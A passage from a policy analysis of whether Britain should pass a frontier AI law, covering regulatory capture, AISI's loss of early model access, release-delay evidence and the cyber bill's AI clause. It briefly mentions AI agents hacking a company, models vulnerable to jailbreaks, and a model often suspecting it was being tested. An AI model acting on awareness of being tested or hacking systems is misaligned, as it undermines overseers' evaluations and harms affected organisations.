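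The reply also depends on how narrowly Parliament defines who is covered. Smith points out that under the October clause, a developer could come under the cyber bill as a critical supplier because an energy company used its open-weight model. Even a small developer might then face duties. A spending threshold in the bill would prevent this.

The government's target of cutting the cost of regulation by 25 per cent covers only the administrative cost of proving compliance. Kingman, a former Treasury official, and Vadera, a former Labour minister, distinguish this from the "policy cost" of doing what a rule requires. If a regulator kept a new model off the British market for eight weeks, the developer's paperwork would count towards the target, but the eight weeks of lost use would not. Departments also have little reason to limit the costs of regulation, since businesses and public services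 bear them. Kingman and Vadera want ministers to publish an estimate of both costs within a year and to hold the total at its July 2024 level. This would be a fair test for an AI bill, provided that ministers also estimated the harm the bill would prevent.

### Overlapping and growing regulators

An AI agent that disrupted an energy supplier and leaked its customers' details would already create work for several bodies. The supplier would have to report the leak to the Information Commission within 72 hours, and the cyber bill would require a first report on the disruption within 24 hours. A frontier regulator would presumably want a third report. The supplier's engineers would be writing all of these while trying to stop the agent. A single form that goes to every regulator would solve much of this problem, but someone would have to get the regulators to agree on it.

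The cyber bill gives regulators more work even without creating a new body. One peer called it an "extremely significant expansion" of existing regulators' powers and workload, and asked whether they had the skills and money to cope. The minister mentioned changes to funding and "fee recovery" in reply, according to Westminster Brief. Fee recovery means charging the regulated companies, so covering a regulator's shortfall would add to their compliance costs.

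Sceptics also expect any new body to expand beyond its original purpose, as Ofcom has. Ofcom was formed in 2003 by merging five broadcasting and telecoms regulators, and has since taken on the post, the BBC and online safety. Parliament gave it these jobs, usually because using an existing regulator was quicker than creating one. A minister responding to a scandal about chatbots or deepfakes would find it just as convenient to give an AI regulator more to do. A narrow remit in the Act would help, though a later Parliament could widen it.

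Even people who want less regulation find it hard to avoid new institutions altogether. Kingman and Vadera's plan for disciplining regulators includes a new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with an outside chair.

### Rules written too early

The sceptics' best example of premature legislation is the EU's AI Act. The draft that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a new set of duties during negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

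British companies have made the same complaint about much milder measures. In 2024 ministers proposed a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI. Most members who contributed to the response by techUK, the industry's trade association, saw no need for one (techUK, 2024). Ministers still published a code in January 2025. Two years of hacking by AI agents and people using them have made the code look like a sensible precaution, although a voluntary code could not have stopped those attacks.

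Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped to write President Trump's AI plan, has a more principled objection. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the state responding to the public's impulses. Ball holds this view even though he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat.

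By Ball's standard, though, Britain has plenty to react to. OpenAI's agents have hacked a company, ministers have blamed AI for an attack on a government department, and polls show that most of the public wants stronger laws. His argument supports starting with duties triggered by events, such as incident reporting, but it is a poor guide to a disaster that leaves no chance to react.

Ministers could also make bad rules easier to remove. The King's Speech in May 2026 included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let departments revise or repeal regulations they considered outdated or burdensome, according to *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (Bacudo, 2026). This would partly address sceptics' worry that rules outlive their purpose, but it would also give companies a permanent reason to lobby for repeal.

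### Whether regulation speeds up adoption

Some people in business share the Commons business committee's view that trust encourages adoption. In November, the British Chambers of Commerce (2026) published a collection of essays, including one by the head of a local chamber on AI governance as "the foundation of trust, growth and competitiveness". Another, by the Labour MP Allison Gardner, puts auditing at the centre of AI leadership. The organisation does not endorse all the contributors' views.

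Millions of people in Britain started using chatbots without any frontier AI law, so a lack of regulation doesn't stop individuals from adopting AI. The argument that regulation encourages adoption is stronger for organisations. A hospital board has to answer for the mistakes of any diagnostic tool it buys, so it may well wait until someone independent has checked the tool. Better assurance could therefore speed up adoption in hospitals and banks without affecting individual use.

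### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to favour the companies it is supposed to regulate. It can happen without bribery. The free-market economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Sceptics of big government still use his theory, as do critics of big technology companies.

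Davies wrote the essay *A Lost Decade?* (2024) for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, when AISI was only a few months old. He accepted that AISI was an attempt to build public expertise, but thought it risked becoming "the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". He doubted that anyone would tolerate this approach in medicine or energy.

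His wider complaint was that Britain had spent a decade trying to win an AI race without deciding what it wanted AI for. The country's strength in AI was narrower than ministers claimed. Britain had 7.2 per cent of the citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, but only 1.9 per cent without DeepMind, which Google owns. Governments had let foreign companies buy DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, and then relied on industry for expertise because their own institutions were weak.

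#### Dependence on access

In 2024 the Grenfell Tower inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory that tested cladding and insulation for manufacturers, had at times put accommodating customers and protecting its standing in the industry before rigour and public safety. AISI doesn't charge developers, but it relies on their goodwill for access to their models, which creates a similar risk.

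AISI's published record is mixed. In May 2024 it reported that the leading models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colours, so customers couldn't tell which products to avoid. It has since become more willing to name the models it tests. In 2026 it published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, although a high hacking score is also good publicity for a model's ability. Its directors' letter to Burnham was less flattering to OpenAI, because it revealed how often GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested. In 2025 AISI's testers helped to find the weakness that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

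AISI was not given access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which fits Davies's warning about dependence better than it fits full capture. A company that had captured its tester would have good reason to send it the new model and quote the results. AISI may also have to stay on good terms with Washington, because Dacombe reports that officials suspect it of influencing access.

A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure to be tactful, as would a duty to publish results under the model's name by a fixed date, with an exception for details that would help attackers. Critics of corporate influence may therefore support the powers that free-market sceptics most want to stop.

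#### Staff moves

An official who hopes to double their salary at Anthropic next year might treat the company leniently now. An official who has just left OpenAI might share its assumptions without noticing.

Some of the moves involve very senior people. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The watchdog for such appointments told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. That period ended in July 2026, just before the argument over an AI law peaked. Clifford's simultaneous roles at ARIA and Anthropic are a more direct conflict of interest.

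However, people's past employers are a poor guide to their opinions. An MP writing in PoliticsHome quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former Google DeepMind researcher and until recently AISI's chief scientist, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet, which is not Google DeepMind's policy. Josh Simons, one of Burnham's main AI advisers, once worked for Meta AI. According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Simons has since written a book calling for technology platforms to be regulated as "utilities for democracy".

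Research on other regulators is also less damning than one might expect. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases impressed future employers. It also found signs of leniency among some lawyers in Washington. Critics would learn more about AISI from figures on where all its departing staff go, and which companies they had tested, than from a handful of famous names.

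Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with the worst cases. When Hogarth, an investor in Anthropic, became chair of the AI taskforce in 2023, he agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies building models like Anthropic's. Civil service rules let departments set conditions on a former official's new job for up to two years. But a strict ban on joining any AI company would put off the people AISI needs. A shorter ban on staff joining a company whose model they have just tested seems a better compromise.

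#### Success measured by investment

Officials can also favour companies because ministers judge officials by how much those companies invest. Davies found that British governments usually measured success in AI by the number of start-ups and "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion) and the amount of private investment. These figures don't fall when a product harms someone, at least until the harm becomes a scandal.

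The two aims appear close together in ministers' speeches. In early 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* praised AISI's technical expertise as a huge advantage, then invited people who wanted to develop AI responsibly to do business in Britain. There is nothing wrong with that invitation, but if ministers use AISI to attract business, an AISI report that drives a large investor away will be unwelcome in the same government that pays for AISI.

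### Where the two groups of sceptics agree

The 2025 action plan promised to make Britain the best state partner for companies building frontier AI. The Adam Smith Institute scoffed that no government could be a good partner while it policed what technology entrepreneurs said online. Davies's reasoning implies that partnership with those companies was the wrong goal. Several proposals for new institutions face opposition from the same two sides.

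| Proposal | Likely free-market objection | Likely objection from critics of corporate influence |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory AISI that cannot give orders | A permanent body that will soon ask for more powers | A free testing service whose findings companies can ignore |
| A frontier regulator that charges developers a levy | It delays products, and customers pay the levy in the end | It depends on a few companies for both its income and its recruits |
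| Detailed rules under the October clause | Companies cannot plan until ministers have written them | Companies with the largest policy teams will shape them |
| An AI Growth Lab that relaxes rules for trials | Officials choose who gets relief from rules that should go for everyone | Companies escape rules that protect the public |

The October clause is open to both objections. Ministers plan to follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even before the clause, techUK complained that the bill left so much to later rules that companies couldn't tell what it would require. A consultation should reduce that uncertainty, but it will also give the biggest companies an early say in their own duties, and few patients' groups or small businesses can afford a team to respond.

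The two groups could combine to defeat a bill, but they would struggle to agree on what one should say. Davies regretted that ministers had made so little use of public assets, such as NHS data, to influence what companies do. Ministers could, for example, share that data only with developers that let AISI test their models. The Adam Smith Institute would probably object that this condition gives developers another reason to build in America.

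## Whether binding law would cost Britain access to models built abroad

The Adam Smith Institute feared that rules would drive AI developers to America. Most frontier developers are already there, so ministers worry instead that those companies might stop offering their models in the UK in response to a British law. By December 2026 this had become the government's main argument against legislating.

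"Access" in this argument can mean testing access, which is AISI's chance to examine a model before its developer releases it, or user access, which is the ability of British people, companies and public bodies to use the model afterwards. Britain can have one without the other, since a developer might release a model there without letting AISI test it first, or let AISI test it thoroughly and then decide that selling it in Britain isn't worth the effort.

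A legal right to test models would make it easier for AISI to examine a reluctant company's models, but it might make that company less keen to sell in Britain. Anyone who says that regulation would reduce Britain's "access" should therefore specify whether they mean access for testing or access to the products.

### How AISI lost early access for 17 days

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

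The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber security policy. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This is plausible, because a country that sees a model that is good at hacking before others do has time to fix its own weaknesses. The official also called the approach "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing Claude Mythos Preview in April.

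Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. It said it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment, so its response is less clear. No one has shown that the request was a legal order, but Anthropic had good reason to treat it as one, because earlier in the year, as Stan noted, the US government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

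On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The White House did not immediately comment when Reuters asked, so the claim about Narayan's part in the decision rests on the *Telegraph*'s account. US agencies may also have finished the reviews they wanted.

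In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was probably longer, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by the time Politico published its story.

### Why both sides cite the dispute

To opponents of a new law, the dispute shows that AISI's position is fragile. The *Guardian* reported in December that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator. If the US government was willing to interrupt access when Britain had no frontier AI law, it might be more willing to do so after a British regulator had fined an American company. Lobbying also seems to have worked within three weeks, whereas the legal argument over Clearview AI took more than three years.

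Supporters of a law reply that Britain relied on goodwill rather than binding rules and lost access anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI can no longer assume it will get privileged access.

The dispute is poor evidence that the US government would punish Britain for regulating AI, because the American official's explanation was about the security of US systems, not British law. But a legal right of access would have helped less than its supporters suggest. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so a rule about AI sold there would not have applied to it.

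A strict rule could have delayed or blocked British access to the other new models. Suppose Parliament had banned the sale of any frontier model until AISI had tested it, and AISI had received Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models on 11 October. Two weeks of testing would have delayed their release to British customers until 25 October, 33 days after the launch, and eight weeks would have delayed it until 6 December, 75 days after the launch. Washington could also have kept models from British customers by withholding them from AISI.

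Parliament could avoid this by giving AISI a right to demand access without halting sales. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to choose in September between a British legal duty and a White House request. It would probably have followed the White House, which has far more power over an American company. Britain could have fined it, but a fine would not have given AISI the model. A right of access would be more useful when a company is reluctant for its own reasons, such as a tight launch schedule or fear of a bad result.

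Events since October make the fear of losing testing access look a little weaker. Within days of Britain regaining access, ministers proposed the clause that would let them inspect foreign AI companies and test their systems. AISI was still testing unreleased models in the following weeks. This is weak evidence, because Parliament has not yet passed the clause and nobody has used the power.

The US position was also changing. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration would find it awkward to object in principle if Britain asked for similar reports, but it could still object to outside testing or control over releases. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and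 Butcher expected the two governments to clash over regulation as soon as AISI regained access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. AISI could help set standards for private firms that test AI, particularly AI used in critical infrastructure. The government could then require those tests when it buys AI, without passing a general AI law. A company that refused would lose a public contract but could still sell to everyone else. This would give ministers some influence at little risk to user access, though it would do nothing about a dangerous model that the government had no plans to buy.

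### How often companies delay releases in Britain

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on user access. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

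| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 11 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26 per cent | about 15 per cent |
| Delay to the most capable model of the day | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

Seven per cent of the 375 releases is about 26 in eight years. None was the most capable model available at the time, as measured by an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Even in the EU, software developers could use Claude 3 Opus through its programming interface on the same day as American developers. So Britain has missed or waited for some products, but regulation hasn't kept it from getting the most capable models.

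The researchers examined 68 delays and non-releases, counting the EU and Britain separately. They judged regulation to be the main cause of 56, or 82 per cent. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned the Act could still become a barrier once the EU began to enforce it.

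The difference between the EU and Britain arose even though their data protection laws are broadly the same. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, a developer's decision to delay depends as much on uncertainty about how the law applies as on what it requires. Parliament could therefore reduce the risk of delays from a frontier AI law by ensuring that the regulator published clear guidance before any duty took effect.

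There are several reasons for caution about these figures:

- The researchers relied on public explanations, and a company whose product isn't ready has an incentive to blame regulators. They describe their attribution of causes as tentative.
- The study covers four American companies, so it can't show how a Chinese or European developer would behave.
- The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and were not due to become enforceable until August 2026.
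- Britain had no frontier AI law in those eight years. The study can show how companies reacted to data protection rules, but it can't show how they would react to compulsory safety tests.

GovAI is not hostile to regulation, which makes its finding about delays more credible. Some of its researchers have proposed a British regulator for frontier AI. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wanted policymakers to consider delays as "a factor" when they design AI rules. That position is much milder than opposing AI regulation altogether.

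Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from Britain or the EU. They restricted a few specialised models, including the hacking model GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected customers. Then US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. A British minister who wants to protect access therefore has at least as much reason to worry about decisions by the US government as about a bill in Parliament.

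### The argument between Reynolds and Byrne

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that Britain should not pass a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He made two main arguments, and a person could accept one without the other.

One argument was that a British law wouldn't work. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). He is right that Parliament can't stop a laboratory in California from building a dangerous model, but this shows only that a law would leave some risks in place. Britain has its own laws against money laundering even though much of the money moves through other countries.

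Reynolds also argued that a law could do harm. Constantin quoted him as saying that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He added that much of the AI race was between the US and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He did not say how likely Britain was to lose access.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, countered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, since foreign carmakers and drug companies already have to meet British standards. But Reynolds was talking about how companies would respond once Parliament had set its terms, and Byrne's point doesn't settle that.

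The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Reynolds was particularly opposed to making independent testing before release a legal duty, which he thought would be counterproductive. Byrne's committee wants that kind of control, but also incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A company might leave Britain to avoid a two-month wait before every launch, but it would probably be much less likely to leave over having to report that its AI agent had hacked someone.

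Other senior figures were moving closer to Byrne's position. In the week before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. She was not necessarily asking for a law, since a norm can be voluntary. But if the head of MI6 thinks every powerful model should be tested first, ministers need to explain what they will do if a company refuses.

If every American company withdrew, as Reynolds fears, British users could turn to open-weight models, which AISI found to be only months behind the best closed ones on cyber skills. Many businesses could manage with these, but the lag would be a serious problem for security teams, because attackers abroad might have a newer model than the people defending a British hospital. Britain would also rely more on Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models. Withdrawal would therefore do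 a lot of harm, and the argument is about how likely it is.

### What each side has to assume about companies

For Reynolds's fear to come true, most of these assumptions would have to hold:

- Complying with a British law would cost developers more than their British sales are worth, or they would fear that other countries would copy it.
- They would withdraw their models, when they could instead comply or launch a few weeks late.
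- The leading companies would all leave. If OpenAI left alone, Anthropic and Google would be delighted to take its British customers.
- Companies would stop cooperating with AISI once a regulator existed, even though AISI finds flaws they want to fix.

Byrne's side has to make assumptions too:

- Britain's market is valuable enough for companies to accept conditions.
- The US government would let them comply.
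- The most dangerous models would be on sale in Britain, so that the conditions applied to them.
- Companies would comply fully, and would not offer Britain a weaker version while selling the best one elsewhere.

A developer might leave Britain over a law it could afford to follow if it feared that other countries would copy that law. Suppose it earns £300 million a year in Britain and the law would cost it £10 million a year. Leaving would cost 30 times as much as staying, so it should stay. But if it expects 40 other countries to pass similar laws, each with its own tests and forms, those laws would cost it another £400 million a year. Leaving Britain might then make sense if doing so deterred the other 40 from passing theirs. Britain could make this less likely by accepting tests and documents that companies had already prepared for other governments.

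Past disputes suggest that companies more often withdraw a product or feature than leave a country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, changed its privacy information and age checks, and restored access after four weeks. Italy has a slightly smaller population than Britain, but it was enforcing an EU-wide law, so OpenAI also had to consider the rest of the EU.

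Canada passed a law the same year to make large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News mattered little to Meta's business, but Google's search engine would be much less useful without it. By the same logic, a developer would be more willing to withdraw a specialised model with few British customers than its main chatbot.

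The most worrying case for Britain involves Apple. Early in 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered the company to provide a way into its customers' most strongly encrypted files. Apple instead withdrew that encryption option from British users. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Apple kept selling phones in Britain throughout, but British customers lost a security feature and American pressure changed British policy. A frontier AI law could well cause the same two problems.

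### Laws that developers already accept

The EU and California have both passed laws for frontier developers, and neither has driven the main companies away. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It was the first enforceable American system aimed specifically at the most powerful models, according to eTrade for all. Anthropic supported the bill before the governor signed it. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

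| | EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and document how | Large developers must publish their safety framework |
| Incidents | Developers must report serious incidents | Developers must report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Official access to a model | The European Commission can demand access to evaluate it | No |
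| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | No |
| Official approval before each release | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU's powers over models are close to what the Commons business committee wants for Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but the Act still applies to it. This is fairly good evidence that companies can tolerate requirements for safety documents and incident reports, and even a power to demand access. It is weaker evidence that they can tolerate a power to withdraw a model, because they may behave differently after the Commission has used it.

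Companies also might not accept the same rules from Britain that they accept from the EU and California. The EU has about 450 million people, more than six times Britain's population. Several of the main developers are based in California and could hardly leave over a reporting duty. A British law would be safest if its requirements were similar, so that a developer could send the same incident report to London, Brussels and Sacramento.

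Existing laws don't fully match, which makes copying them harder. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found growing agreement on the outline of frontier rules but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope. For example, California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so Britain would have to choose one or add a third.

Neither law requires official approval before every release. China comes closer, since companies there must pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, but American security concerns and Chinese censorship are enough to explain that. So nobody knows how American companies would respond to compulsory approval in a friendly country. Reynolds's warning is much more persuasive against compulsory approval than against the reporting and access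 duties that companies already accept in the EU.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposes to address the risk of acting alone through the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 will agree in 2027. If every major country had the same rules, a company couldn't avoid them by leaving Britain. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November about the pace of their research and what governments should do.

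Company leaders can help shape such an agreement, but only their governments can make it. According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Britain could use its presidency to lead on global guardrails, provided it won the support of the US and China. Each of the compact's four principles would require something different from them.

| Principle | What it would need from the US | What it would need from China |
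|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Limits on how far companies let AI build AI, even while they race Chinese rivals | The same limits, and a way for other countries to check them |
| Openness about risks, with quick incident reports | Willingness to share its companies' reports with other governments | Reports on Chinese models that reach foreign governments too |
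| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Permission for foreign testers to see models early | Permission for outsiders to test closed Chinese models |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Better protection against the theft of models | Restraint in publishing the weights of dangerous models |

Incident reporting looks like the easiest measure to agree with the US, because the administration has already told developers to report incidents to it. Independent checking will probably be harder. In September the US wanted to see new models before its closest allies did, and it is unlikely to give Chinese or even neutral experts better access than those allies. A compromise might let US agencies see each model first, with a fixed deadline for sharing it with partners.

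Distrust between the United States and China has some basis. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If American officials think China could steal a model, they have less reason to believe China's promises about how it will use AI. They also have more reason to limit who handles American models, although AISI doesn't normally need its own copy.

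Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions because neither AI superpower created it. This is an advantage, and several other countries already use its testing software. But AISI depends on American companies for its most important work, and China saw in September how quickly the US government could interrupt that work. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether a British tester would publish findings that embarrassed the White House.

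At Britain's 2023 summit, the US and China were among the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI but imposed no duties. In February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, while the US and Britain refused. The G20 can publish a declaration without one of its members, as it did when the US boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. But an AI agreement without the US would leave out the country where most frontier development happens.

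Britain would still need a law even if a compact succeeded. G20 declarations don't bind companies, so each government would have to turn its promises into domestic legal duties. If Reynolds thinks no country should legislate first, every country could wait for the others. Ministers could avoid this by preparing a bill now and bringing its strictest parts into force only when other countries had passed similar rules.

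Britain has already passed a law affecting many of the same companies without waiting for an international deal. In 2020 it introduced a 2 per cent digital services tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, and promised to remove it once countries agreed on a global system. The US threatened tariffs in response. Google and Amazon passed on much of the cost to their British customers, but neither left, and the tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25. More than 130 countries backed a global deal in 2021, but the part meant to replace such taxes had not taken effect four years later.

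## Whether ministers can have flexible powers and still answer to Parliament

The digital services tax was easy to write into an Act because a rate of 2 per cent means the same thing every year, whereas what counts as a dangerous AI model changes. If Parliament puts the details of an AI law in the Act itself, they will soon be out of date. Leaving them to ministers lets the rules keep up, but MPs and peers then lose much of their say over what the law requires.

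Britain's cyber security rules for essential services show how long changes can take when ministers have no power to update the law. Ministers made the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 under a power that came with EU membership, and they lost that power when Britain left. In November 2022 they announced that they would extend the rules to companies that run other organisations' IT systems. The extension needed an Act, and four years later those companies still have no such duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose those duties and let ministers make many later changes through secondary legislation.

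### How secondary legislation works

Ministers write the rules in a document called a statutory instrument. Under the "negative" procedure, the rules stand unless either House votes them down, normally within 40 days. Under the "affirmative" procedure, both Houses must approve them. In an emergency, ministers can sometimes bring rules into force immediately and ask for approval afterwards. MPs and peers can almost never amend an instrument, and a Commons committee debates each one for at most 90 minutes. The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979.

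The first coronavirus lockdown in England shows both the attraction and the danger of giving ministers flexible powers. The regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and MPs did not vote on them until 4 May. Waiting for a vote would have been reckless, but for more than five weeks the police enforced severe limits on ordinary life that MPs had not approved.

Some Acts go further and let ministers use regulations to change the Act itself. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power. The cyber bill contained one, under which a minister could change how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny a code of practice must receive. A Lords committee that checks how much power bills give to ministers objected. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then proposed removing the power, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).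 It is hard to see why a minister who wants to update technical rules quickly also needs to rewrite the rules on scrutiny.

The courts are a partial check, because judges can strike down regulations that go beyond the Act they are made under. In 2023 ministers used regulations to let the police restrict protests that caused "more than minor" disruption, although the Act said "serious". Peers had already rejected the same change in a bill. Both Houses then approved the regulations, but the High Court ruled them unlawful in 2024 and the Court of Appeal agreed the next year. The judges could do this because the meaning of "serious" has limits. Courts would find it much harder to strike down regulations made under an AI law that let ministers act whenever they "consider it appropriate".

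Regulations also take time. If ministers consult for 12 weeks, spend another 12 revising the draft, and wait eight weeks for Parliament's approval, the process takes about seven and a half months. At AISI's five-month doubling rate, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would nearly triple in that time. The process would be much faster than the six years the Online Safety Act took, but still too slow for setting a test score or a computing threshold. Ministers would probably leave those to guidance written by technical staff, with even less involvement from Parliament.

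### What the AI clause would allow

Ministers tabled the AI clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper, they presented it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith described it in more alarming terms, as a power for the government to inspect AI companies, test their systems, order developers to test their own models and punish those that refused. The two accounts are compatible, since investigating an AI incident properly requires examining the model.

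They imply different triggers, however. A power to investigate incidents applies once something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Ministers could use a general power to inspect whenever they are worried, perhaps before a model's release. That difference matters more than anything else in the clause, because only the general power would let AISI see a reluctant developer's new model before the public does. Before the clause was tabled, Narayan had emphasised near misses and lessons from incidents, but he also wanted the bill to protect against "loss of control risks", which may need attention before any incident.

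The bill applies mainly to essential services such as water, energy and health, along with data centres and the companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also introduces "critical suppliers". As ministers first drafted it, a regulator could designate a company as one only if:

- it supplied goods or services directly to an organisation that the bill covers;
- it relied on computer systems to do so;
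- a failure of those systems could disrupt the service;
- the disruption would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

Smith expects the bill to cover AI developers by this route. A developer that sells a water company access to its model could well meet the test. The test fits open-weight developers badly, because they may have no contract with the water company and may not know it exists. Ministers would need to resolve this before the clause could work for open models.

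The clause would therefore allow regulation of AI companies "located anywhere in the world", as Smith says, but only if their models are connected to a service or supplier that the bill covers. The Information Commissioner's Office had already regulated AI in the case of Snap's chatbot, so Smith is wrong to suggest that this would be the first time the British state could do so.

In the bill's original version, regulators could fine a company up to £17 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the more serious breaches. The limit rose to 10 per cent for a company that defied a national security direction. If ministers applied the 4 per cent limit to a developer with sales of £30 billion, the maximum fine would be £1.2 billion. Collecting it from an American developer would be harder, because American courts don't normally enforce foreign governments' fines,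 though a developer with a London office and British customers would have more to lose by not paying.

Much of the detail will come later, in secondary legislation that ministers have promised. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the bill's main reforms also depend on further regulations. Parliament could therefore pass the clause this winter without requiring any developer to change anything for months.

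Ministers also decided to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This should reassure companies that their secrets won't be shared too widely. But the limit would exclude Japan, South Korea and Singapore, whose AI safety institutes might be dealing with the same faulty model.

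### Late tabling and the bill's passage

Ministers added the AI clause after the bill had been in Parliament for 11 months. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the earlier dates, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives the latest.

- 12 November 2025: ministers introduce the bill in the Commons.
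- February 2026: a Commons committee examines it line by line.
- 16 June: the Commons passes it.
- July: two Lords committees report on it, one of them on the powers it gives ministers.
- September: peers examine it in committee.
- 19 October: ministers table the AI clause.
- 24 November: MPs consider the changes made in the Lords.
- 7 December: peers are due to consider the Commons' response.

The two Houses now send the bill back and forth until they agree on the text. At this stage they can debate only the points they still disagree on, so peers can't reopen anything that MPs accepted unchanged on 24 November.

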